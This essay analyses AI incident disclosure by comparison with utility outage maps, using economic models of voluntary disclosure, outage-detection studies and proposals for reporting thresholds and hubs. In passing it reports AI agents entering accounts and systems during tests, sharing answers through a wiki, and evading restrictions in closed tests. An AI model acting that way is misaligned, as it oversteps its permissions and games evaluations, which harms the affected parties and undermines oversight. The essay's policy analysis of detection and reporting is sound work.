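When 40 houses lose power, everyone at home knows immediately. If the outage map shows the outage, most of them have no reason to call, so the utility gets fewer calls when it is busiest. Publishing also takes little work. A house without electricity is clearly an outage, so nobody has to judge whether to count it. Modern monitoring equipment already gives utilities detailed records of interruptions, as Dunn and colleagues point out, and the map normally takes its figures from the utility's own software.

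A bad-looking map also costs a utility few sales, because most customers can't switch to another company's power lines.

Outsiders can see some AI incidents too. A user sees a chatbot's dangerous answer, but may not recognise the danger or know how many others received the same advice. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered, as it is for pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories each have some of the information. They cite an emergency room study in which staff reports identified new incidents most often, but reports from patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped.

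Outsiders can do much less when an AI agent breaks the rules inside its developer's systems. The only evidence may be in the developer's logs, and someone there has to decide whether it amounts to an incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises companies that the category they choose for an AI problem can determine which staff respond, which procedure they follow and whether a duty to report applies. Calling something a bug instead of an incident may therefore mean that the company doesn't have to report it. Utilities also have to make some judgements, such as whether a shutoff to prevent wildfires was planned, but they don't have to judge whether the power is off.

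### Why silence might give a developer away

Economists have a well-known argument that firms will disclose even unflattering facts when no law requires it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number inside but cannot lie about it.

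If a seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. They should assume that an unlabeled box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even with no competitors. Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. He calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

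Suppose four AI developers of equal size have 10, 20, 30 and 40 serious incidents in a year. Customers know these four totals but not which developer has which. A developer loses $1 million in sales for each incident customers believe it has had. If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, 25, and each developer loses $25 million. The developer with 10 incidents can cut its loss to $10 million by publishing its total. Customers then assume an average of 30 for the other three, so each of them loses $30 million if they all stay silent.

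| Totals of the developers still silent | What customers assume about each | What the best of them saves by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | $15 million |
| 20, 30, 40 | 30 | $10 million |
| 30, 40 | 35 | $5 million |
| 40 | 40 | Nothing |

Economists call this process unravelling. In the end, only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can work out its total anyway. Vague statements fail to hide the number of incidents for the same reason. If developers could have any number of incidents, customers should take "fewer than 30" to mean 29. When OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its agents had entered "a few" accounts during other tests, a fully sceptical reader would have assumed the largest number the phrase allows.

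### When silence is safe

Unravelling depends on several conditions. Grossman assumes that the seller knows the number of apples and can announce it at negligible cost, and that customers can check it for free. Milgrom adds that the audience must be able to detect when someone is withholding information.

If disclosure is expensive, some firms will stay silent. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises a 1983 result by the economist Robert Verrecchia that firms need better news to publish when the fixed cost of disclosing is higher. Suppose publishing costs each of the four developers $7 million in legal work and dealings with regulators. The developers with 10 and 20 incidents still publish, because doing so saves them $15 million and $10 million respectively. The developer with 30 would save only $5 million, so it and the developer with 40 stay silent, and customers can't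 tell the two apart. At a cost of $12 million, only the developer with 10 incidents would publish.

A utility with working software can show one more outage at almost no cost. For an AI developer, the legal risk of disclosure probably rises with the number and severity of its incidents, since each may create another potential plaintiff. Detailed accounts can also reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Arnold and Llerena favour more disclosure but accept that such concerns are real.

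Firms can also stay silent when disclosure would not affect their future earnings, provided that outsiders don't know whether they have anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives this uncertainty as one reason managers withhold such information from investors.

To see how this works, suppose there are eight developers, two with each of the four totals. One of each pair has searched its logs and knows its total. The other hasn't searched and has nothing to publish. The developers that know they had 10 and 20 incidents publish. That leaves six silent developers: the four that haven't searched, with 100 incidents between them, and the two that know they had 30 and 40. Their average is

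(100 + 30 + 40) / 6 ≈ 28.

The developer that knows it had 30 incidents is better off staying silent, because customers will then assume it had 28, and the one with 40 gains even more. Customers can't tell either of them from the developers that haven't looked for incidents. If three quarters of developers had looked instead of half, customers would assume a silent developer had about 31 incidents, and developers that knew they had 30 would publish too.

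Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. CenterPoint's missing outage map during Hurricane Beryl could not suggest that there were few outages, because more than two million customers had no power. But if an AI developer says nothing about a closed test, outsiders can't tell whether its agents behaved well, misbehaved or weren't monitored.

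The reason for a company's silence also affects how investors value its shares. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager who, in every case, discloses only sufficiently good news. If disclosure is costly and investors know that the manager has information, the shares trade below the company's expected cash flows. If investors are unsure whether the manager has information, the shares can trade above expected cash flows.

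Unlike apples, AI incidents also have no convenient unit for counting. Grossman excludes claims that no third party can easily check, such as a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". The claim "We had 20 incidents" is hardly easier to check, because the total depends on how the developer selects and groups its cases.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that customers treat silence as bad news. If the customers in the example took silence to mean no incidents, the developer with 10 incidents would lose $10 million by publishing and nothing by staying silent. All four developers would then stay silent, the opposite of what Grossman and Milgrom predict. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face greater scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If they are right, AI developers' situation is closer to the one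 in which all four stay silent.

| Condition for unravelling | Utility | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders know there is something to report | Yes, if they have lost power | Often not, especially in internal testing |
| Publishing costs little | Yes, once the software works | No, if it brings lawsuits, scrutiny or security risks |
| Outsiders can check the record | Customers can check their own outage, but not the total | Rarely |
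| Customers can reward a good record | Hardly, because most can't switch | Yes, many can change to another model |

Utilities meet the first two conditions but have little to gain from customers' approval. They probably publish outage maps because the maps reduce calls and help people plan, not because silence would lose them sales. This also fits their habit of leaving out small outages, which few people notice. AI developers have customers who could reward a good record, but those customers can't tell whether a developer that publishes few incidents had few or left some out.

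### The penalty for looking harder

A firm that gets better at detecting problems can make its own record look worse. The best evidence from electricity is a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, *An Examination of Temporal Trends in Electricity Reliability* (Eto, LaCommare and colleagues, 2012). It used up to ten years of annual reliability figures, from 2000 to 2009, for 155 utilities that together sold about half of US electricity. It estimated how the figures changed when a utility installed or upgraded an automated outage management system, controlling for the utility's size, local temperatures, the general trend over time and lasting differences between utilities.

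Utilities with a new or upgraded system reported a SAIDI (the average time a customer spends without power in a year) nearly 29% higher with major events included and nearly 14% higher without them. These percentages are approximations from a logarithmic model, and the exact values are about 33% and 15%. People in the industry had long suspected that manual methods under-reported the problem, and Eto and colleagues say the result confirms this.

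The number of interruptions per customer, SAIFI, did not change significantly, so the evidence does not show that better detection finds more outages. The old methods may have mostly mismeasured how long outages lasted, for example by timing them only from when somebody called. They may also have missed many small outages, but these would barely change SAIFI, because an outage at one house adds only one customer interruption.

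The study shows a correlation, and utilities may have bought new software because their service was already getting worse. When Eto and colleagues let the software's effect change over time, SAIDI with major events rose by 38% at first and then fell by about 4% a year. At that rate, the increase would take about nine years to disappear. The later decline is only weakly significant, but it may mean utilities used the better data to restore power faster. Reported reliability still worsened by roughly 2% a year after the team allowed for the software, so better measurement did not explain the whole trend.

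A follow-up study, *Assessing Changes in the Reliability of the U.S. Electric Power System* (Larsen, LaCommare and colleagues, 2015), found a smaller effect. It applied seven models to 13 years of data from 195 utilities. In five of them, having an outage management system was associated with a SAIDI about 9% to 11% higher, excluding major events. In the other two, including the team's preferred model, the difference was about 4% and not statistically significant. Those two models covered fewer than half as many utilities, mainly because many had no data on underground lines, so an effect was harder to detect. The preferred model again showed no significant link with the number of interruptions. Automated systems probably do raise reported outage time, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

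The effect could be much larger for AI. Customers report many of the outages that a utility's equipment misses, but perhaps nobody will report an agent that misbehaves in a closed test. Suppose a developer has 500 incidents in a year, detects 20% of them and publishes those 100. The next year, it fixes some of the causes and improves its monitoring, so it has 400 incidents, detects 60% and publishes 240. Its published total has more than doubled, although its true total has fallen by a fifth.

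Reporting laws can make this worse, because a company that never looked for incidents can truthfully say it knows of none. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and no rule specifies how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

Customers who are sceptical of silence could reverse that incentive. In the example with eight developers, customers assume that a silent developer had about 28 incidents. A developer that searched its logs could publish its total if it found 10 or 20 incidents and stay silent if it found 30 or 40. Customers would then assume about 22 incidents on average, saving the developer nearly $7 million, minus the cost of the search. But if customers take silence as a sign of safety, searching can only make the developer's public record worse.

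Like utilities, developers have other reasons to look for incidents. A developer has to notice what its agents are doing before it can stop them, just as a utility has to know about an outage before it can repair it.

### Reasons to publish anyway

Some developers have published damaging accounts that the law did not clearly require. OpenAI's post about the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence of openness by itself, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and might have identified the source. OpenAI's further disclosures are stronger evidence. It later revealed that the trouble had started in May, and in September it disclosed incidents from its own training runs that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

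Disclosure by one company may also encourage others. Anthropic apparently disclosed the three break-ins during its own tests on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's admission may have made it riskier for Anthropic to stay silent, which would fit the unravelling argument. It may also simply have prompted Anthropic to search its logs.

Outside pressure can have a similar effect. Banerjee and colleagues find that public information can lead managers to disclose more, although people commonly assume it makes disclosure unnecessary. OpenAI promised a regular disclosure process when it confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki to share answers.

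Openness can also build trust, though a company may not be able to earn much of it alone. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. He thinks people trust aviation more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. His argument gives careful developers a good reason to want every company's incidents published, but less reason to publish their own while competitors don't publish theirs.

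People disagree about whether disclosure increases the risk of lawsuits. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says that incident reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, replies that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company that learned from incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably.

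Jeanmarie's argument works best for companies that fixed what they found. A company that recorded a warning and did nothing has created evidence against itself. California accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, but it also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices, so disclosing too little carries legal risk as well.

Official assurances may help only a little. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm network act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice. The Commission's assurance also concerns reports to authorities, not public posts. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear fines don't volunteer information. A developer's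 public incident page has to serve both purposes, because its readers include engineers who could learn from it and lawyers who could sue over it.

Utilities, like AI developers, have reason to fear regulators and damage to their reputations. After Hurricane Beryl, Texas investigated CenterPoint, and the utility's customers were openly angry. But regulators judge reliability mainly from compulsory statistics. California's utility regulator, CPUC (2026), explains that SAIDI, SAIFI and similar measures let regulators follow a utility's performance over time and compare service territories. A utility would therefore gain little with regulators by leaving an outage off its map. AI developers have no comparable official record, so each incident they voluntarily disclose becomes a larger part of the evidence against them.

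## How can a self-published record be checked and made comparable?

An outage leaves signs outside the utility's own records. Home internet connections go offline, streets look dark in satellite images, and sensors plugged into wall sockets lose power. Researchers have used each of these signs to measure outages without the utility's help.

### Probing internet addresses

Bayat, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Down for Failure*, tracked the power supply by contacting home internet connections. They started with about 200 million residential addresses in the United States and sent each one a short test message, or ping, every six hours. Each address has a score, which the system updates after every ping:

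new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × result.

The result is 1 if the address responds to the ping and 0 if it doesn't. One missed ping lowers a score of 0.90 only to 0.891, but an address that often fails to respond for no reason ends up with a low score.

For each county, the system then selects up to a few hundred addresses, favouring those with high scores, and pings them every two to ten minutes. If far fewer answer than their scores predict, something has failed. To tell a power cut from an internet fault, the system checks whether subscribers of every internet provider in the county dropped out together. In Haywood County, North Carolina, subscribers of every provider dropped out on 16 September 2018, when utilities reported up to 7% of customers without power. Over the next two days, only one provider's subscribers dropped out, and the utilities reported no considerable outage.

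The main test was Hurricane Florence, which hit the Carolinas that month. The system agreed with utility data from PowerOutage.us about 90% of the time, but that figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only outages that affected at least half of a county's customers, and it allows the two sources to differ by up to six hours. It also counts as agreement every county that both sources showed as having power. If 10 of 100 counties had outages, a system that never reported one would still agree 90% of the time.

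The disagreements are more informative. In Columbus County, the utility data kept showing an outage after most of the chosen addresses were responding again. The utility data were probably out of date, because home connections rarely work without mains power. In Jones County, nearly all the addresses stopped responding, although the utility data never showed more than 30% of customers without power. That case is less clear, because residents may have switched off their equipment before evacuating.

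Probing would miss the outage at the 40 houses. They are 0.2% of the customers in a county with 20,000 customers, and even the most sensitive setting Bayat and colleagues mention needs a shortfall of 1%. The method also puts some addresses in the wrong county, because the location database places at most 86% of them within 50 kilometres of their true position.

Newer work can detect outages without sending pings. *Internet Outage Detection using Passive Analysis (Poster Abstract and Poster)* (2022) infers outages from gaps in the traffic that reaches B-Root, one of the servers at the top of the internet's naming system. Over seven days, this method detected 84% of the outage time found by an established probing system. But the poster's figures imply that the probing system recorded the network as working during 86% of the outage time the new method reported. Either the new method raises many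 false alarms or the older one misses many outages.

*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes a public service, IODA, that combines probing with internet routing data and stray background traffic. Both IODA and the B-Root method are designed to detect internet outages of any kind, so researchers studying power cuts would still have to establish the cause.

### Satellite images and sensors in homes

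NASA's Black Marble dataset provides one night-time image a day, with pixels about 500 metres across. *Multimodal Power Outage Prediction for Rapid Disaster Response and Resource Allocation* (2024) measures an outage by dividing a night's brightness by the average of the last three monthly images. For example, a district whose brightness drops from an average of 20 units to 5 is at 25% of normal. *GeoOutageKG* (2025) links Black Marble images of Florida to EAGLE-I's county outage counts, making the two easier to compare.

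The satellite images need no cooperation from a utility, so they could help in rural counties where EAGLE-I has no data. But they miss any outage that begins and ends between two passes, and clouds can hide the ground. Shah's *Exploring Power Grid Inconsistencies Using Satellite Data in Accra, Ghana* found that widespread outages were easier to detect than local ones and that the method underestimated how unreliable the grid was.

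Sensors in homes provide the strongest evidence that a utility's own figures can leave out most small outages. *Watching the Grid* (Klugman, Adkins and colleagues, 2021) describes 462 plug-in sensors placed in homes and businesses in Accra between June 2018 and December 2019, usually three to a transformer. Each sensor reports over the mobile network when it loses power. Because someone may have just unplugged it, the system counts an outage only if nearby sensors lose power at almost the same time.

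The sensors' figures largely matched the utility's for large outages. The utility reported almost no small outages, but the sensors found so many that counting them at times nearly doubled the total number of interruptions per customer. *Speaking Truth to Power* (Klugman, 2021) reports a more extreme case from one district in September 2018, where the sensors' measurements of outages on neighbourhood lines were 166 times the utility's figures.

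The utility may not have been hiding anything, because its automatic monitoring covered only the higher-voltage parts of the grid. Klugman and colleagues still call a regulator's dependence on self-reported figures "a real conflict of interest". They also caution that their system is a research system and that the result is not beyond doubt.

Sensors miss small outages too. When Klugman put 25 sensors under one transformer instead of three, about 40% of the outages they recorded were small, and the usual three would probably have missed many of those.

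Later deployments vary in scale. The International Growth Centre reports on sensors in 48 businesses in Freetown, Sierra Leone, from November 2024 to July 2025. In the United States, the company behind the Ting home sensor says its network has a sensor within a mile of 95% of homes. But a sensor a mile away may well be on a different neighbourhood line, so it could keep power while the 40 houses lose it.

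### Who can check an AI developer?

The people harmed by an AI system are the closest equivalent to sensors in homes, but their reports may never become public. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had problems with products told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, companies will hold most of their reports.

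Outside investigators can look for traces of incidents on other companies' systems, as researchers did when they found more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached. Their findings allow a rough test of how complete the developer's record is. Suppose investigators independently find 20 incidents, and the record already contains 12 of them. If those 20 are typical, the developer publishes about 60% of the incidents that outsiders can detect. The test gives no estimate for incidents they can't detect.

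*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) says that databases built from news reports probably contain a small fraction of all incidents, but gives no estimate. Such sources can still reveal things that developers don't know. Gomez and colleagues describe a Russian influence campaign that used AI and came to light through intelligence work, journalism and independent audits. They conclude that even shared data from every AI developer would not have exposed it.

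Whistleblowers can reveal internal events, but only those that staff have noticed and someone is willing to risk reporting. Croxton and colleagues want legal protection for whistleblowers, and cite reports that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from speaking out.

None of these sources would reveal an agent that evades its restrictions in a closed test if it harms nobody and staff don't notice. If staff do notice, outsiders still depend on a leak or on the developer's permission to look, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry": developers are almost the only people who can see the early stages of most AI incidents, and they have the least incentive to report them.

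### What a quality score can show

EAGLE-I's Data Quality Index measures how well Oak Ridge collects the data, but not whether a utility's own figures are true. It combines four parts into one number, which are successful collection (weighted 0.4), time enabled (0.3), customer coverage (0.2) and spatial precision (0.1).

Suppose Oak Ridge collects data perfectly from every utility in two regions. In one, the utilities publish every outage as a point on a map, which earns 75 for precision. In the other, they hide all outages of 500 customers or fewer but publish county totals, which earn 100. The scores are

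- publishing everything: 40 + 30 + 20 + 7.5 = 97.5
- hiding small outages: 40 + 30 + 20 + 10 = 100.

The region with the less complete record gets the higher score. The index also weights utilities by number of customers, so failures at small ones barely change the score. If the parser for a cooperative with 3,000 customers failed all year in a region of 10 million, the region's score would fall by about 0.01 points.

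In the annual check that Brelsford and colleagues describe, the team compares its numbers with each utility's map, which catches copying errors, and looks for implausible jumps. Neither step would reveal an outage that the utility left off its map. Checking for such omissions requires independent measurements or the utility's internal records, such as the detailed Massachusetts data in *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data*.

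A similar index for AI incidents could show which developers' pages a database covers and how reliably it checks them. But a developer could omit its worst incidents without lowering the score. An auditor could find such omissions by drawing a random sample of cases from the developer's internal records and checking how many it had published.

### Six disclosures that would repair most of the damage

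Publishers can make their records far more useful without agreeing on one reporting threshold. The errors described in earlier sections suggest that each publisher should disclose six things.

| Disclosure | What an AI developer would publish | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | The lowest severity it publishes, and any exclusions | Assuming that omitted incidents never happened |
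| Dated rule changes | When it changed its threshold, monitoring or way of counting | Mistaking a change in reporting for a change in safety |
| "Nothing to report" entries | A statement that monitoring ran during the period and found nothing above the threshold | Mistaking a gap for a quiet period |
| Permanent archive | Every entry and correction, with the dates of the incident and of publication | Losing old incidents or earlier versions |
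| Counting rule | What counts as one incident, and how many events each entry covers | Comparing totals that group events differently |
| Denominator | Conversations, users or agent-hours, with internal testing separate | Mistaking heavier use for greater danger |

A utility could make the same disclosures with little extra work by stating the smallest outage it reports, keeping a list of finished outages and publishing the number of customers served in each area.

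The list of rule changes has to include changes in monitoring. Otherwise, a developer that starts looking harder for incidents will appear to have become less safe, just as utilities reported more outage time after they installed better software. A "nothing to report" entry is equally misleading if the developer wasn't monitoring for incidents.

Developers will probably resist publishing denominators most, because usage figures are commercially valuable. They could round the figures or publish them late. They could also give the number of incidents below their threshold without describing them. With that number and the counting rule, a reader could work out how many incidents the developer knew about. None of these disclosures would reveal an incident that a developer failed to detect or deliberately hid.

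### Comparing records at the higher threshold

If two publishers use different thresholds, a reader can compare them fairly by counting only incidents at or above the higher threshold, because both records should be complete there. For example, Idaho Power's map starts at 10 customers, so a fair comparison with Rocky Mountain Power leaves out Rocky Mountain Power's outages of nine customers or fewer.

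The same method works for AI incidents if each entry states its severity. Suppose two developers, C and D, rate incidents on the same scale of 1 to 5. C publishes every incident rated 2 or higher, and D publishes every incident rated 3 or higher.

| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 90 | Not published |
| Level 3 | 20 | 35 |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 7 | 10 |
| All published incidents | 117 | 45 |
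| Incidents at level 3 or above | 27 | 45 |
| Agent-hours | 9 million | 30 million |
| Incidents at level 3 or above per million agent-hours | 3 | 1.5 |

C's published total is 2.6 times D's, but D has more incidents at level 3 and above. Dividing by agent-hours reverses the order again, giving C twice D's rate. A reader needs both the thresholds and the agent-hours to reach that result.

The comparison also requires both developers to group events the same way and look equally hard for them. It loses detail as well, because the reader has to ignore C's 90 incidents at level 2. If D published only level 5 incidents, there would be almost nothing left to compare.

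The severity of an AI incident is also harder to measure than the number of customers without power. When Gomez and colleagues tested a severity scale on real cases, neither the mass production of fake sexual images nor psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any category of harm, although regulators had treated both as severe. Facts that anyone can count are a safer measure, and European rules for financial firms use thresholds of this kind, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

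### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm, while systems for near misses tend to be voluntary. Near misses matter because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

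Croxton and colleagues propose a voluntary national hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets standards but doesn't regulate AI companies. The hub would accept confidential reports of incidents and hazards from companies, researchers and the public, and cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Companies that let the hub share a redacted version of their reports could get better access to everyone else's. Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, supports the plan and notes that a House committee approved a related bill in September 2024.

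The model for a neutral host is aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, partly because the regulator generally can't use them to punish the people who file them. But Wei and Heim found that a neutral host was not enough in rail, where NASA runs a similar system and only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. They doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have, because competition makes developers reluctant to share information.

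ODIN, the voluntary project for outage data, covers about 30% of customers and sets no reporting threshold. The proposed hub could have a similar problem, because it would request a lot of information but require very little. Companies could leave out their thresholds and denominators, and the hub might then collect many useful warnings without being able to show whether incidents were becoming more common. It could avoid this by requiring regular contributors to make the six disclosures while keeping most incident details optional.

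Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reports of a few kinds of event before anyone has confirmed harm, much as countries must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox. Their reason is that a developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next, while the people who see the harm may not know that AI played a part. Gomez and colleagues also want categories and units agreed before reporting starts, so that reports from different companies are comparable. Dixon and Frase have proposed a single reporting standard for government, industry and nonprofits, according to Wei and Heim.

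Experience with outages supports that emphasis on common definitions. Texas made outage maps compulsory but did not require the number of customers affected, so utilities can comply and still publish data that nobody can add up. Loose wording also lets companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

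Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society suggests combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, according to Bloomberg Government. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would remain voluntary.

Electricity outage reporting is already divided in a similar way, between compulsory emergency reports and mostly voluntary maps. At the western utility that Dunn and colleagues studied, a record of only those emergencies would have missed more than half of the time customers spent without power. A mix can therefore give a good count of the worst AI incidents, but the voluntary part will need the six disclosures to show anything about less serious ones.

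Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might produce little useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. His objection has some support from cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. But mandates can do some good. Wei and Heim also cite a study in which compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

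A legal duty to describe every minor AI incident could be expensive, because staff may have to investigate each event before classifying it. Requiring developers to state their threshold, counting rule and denominator would cost much less and make the incidents they already publish easier to interpret.
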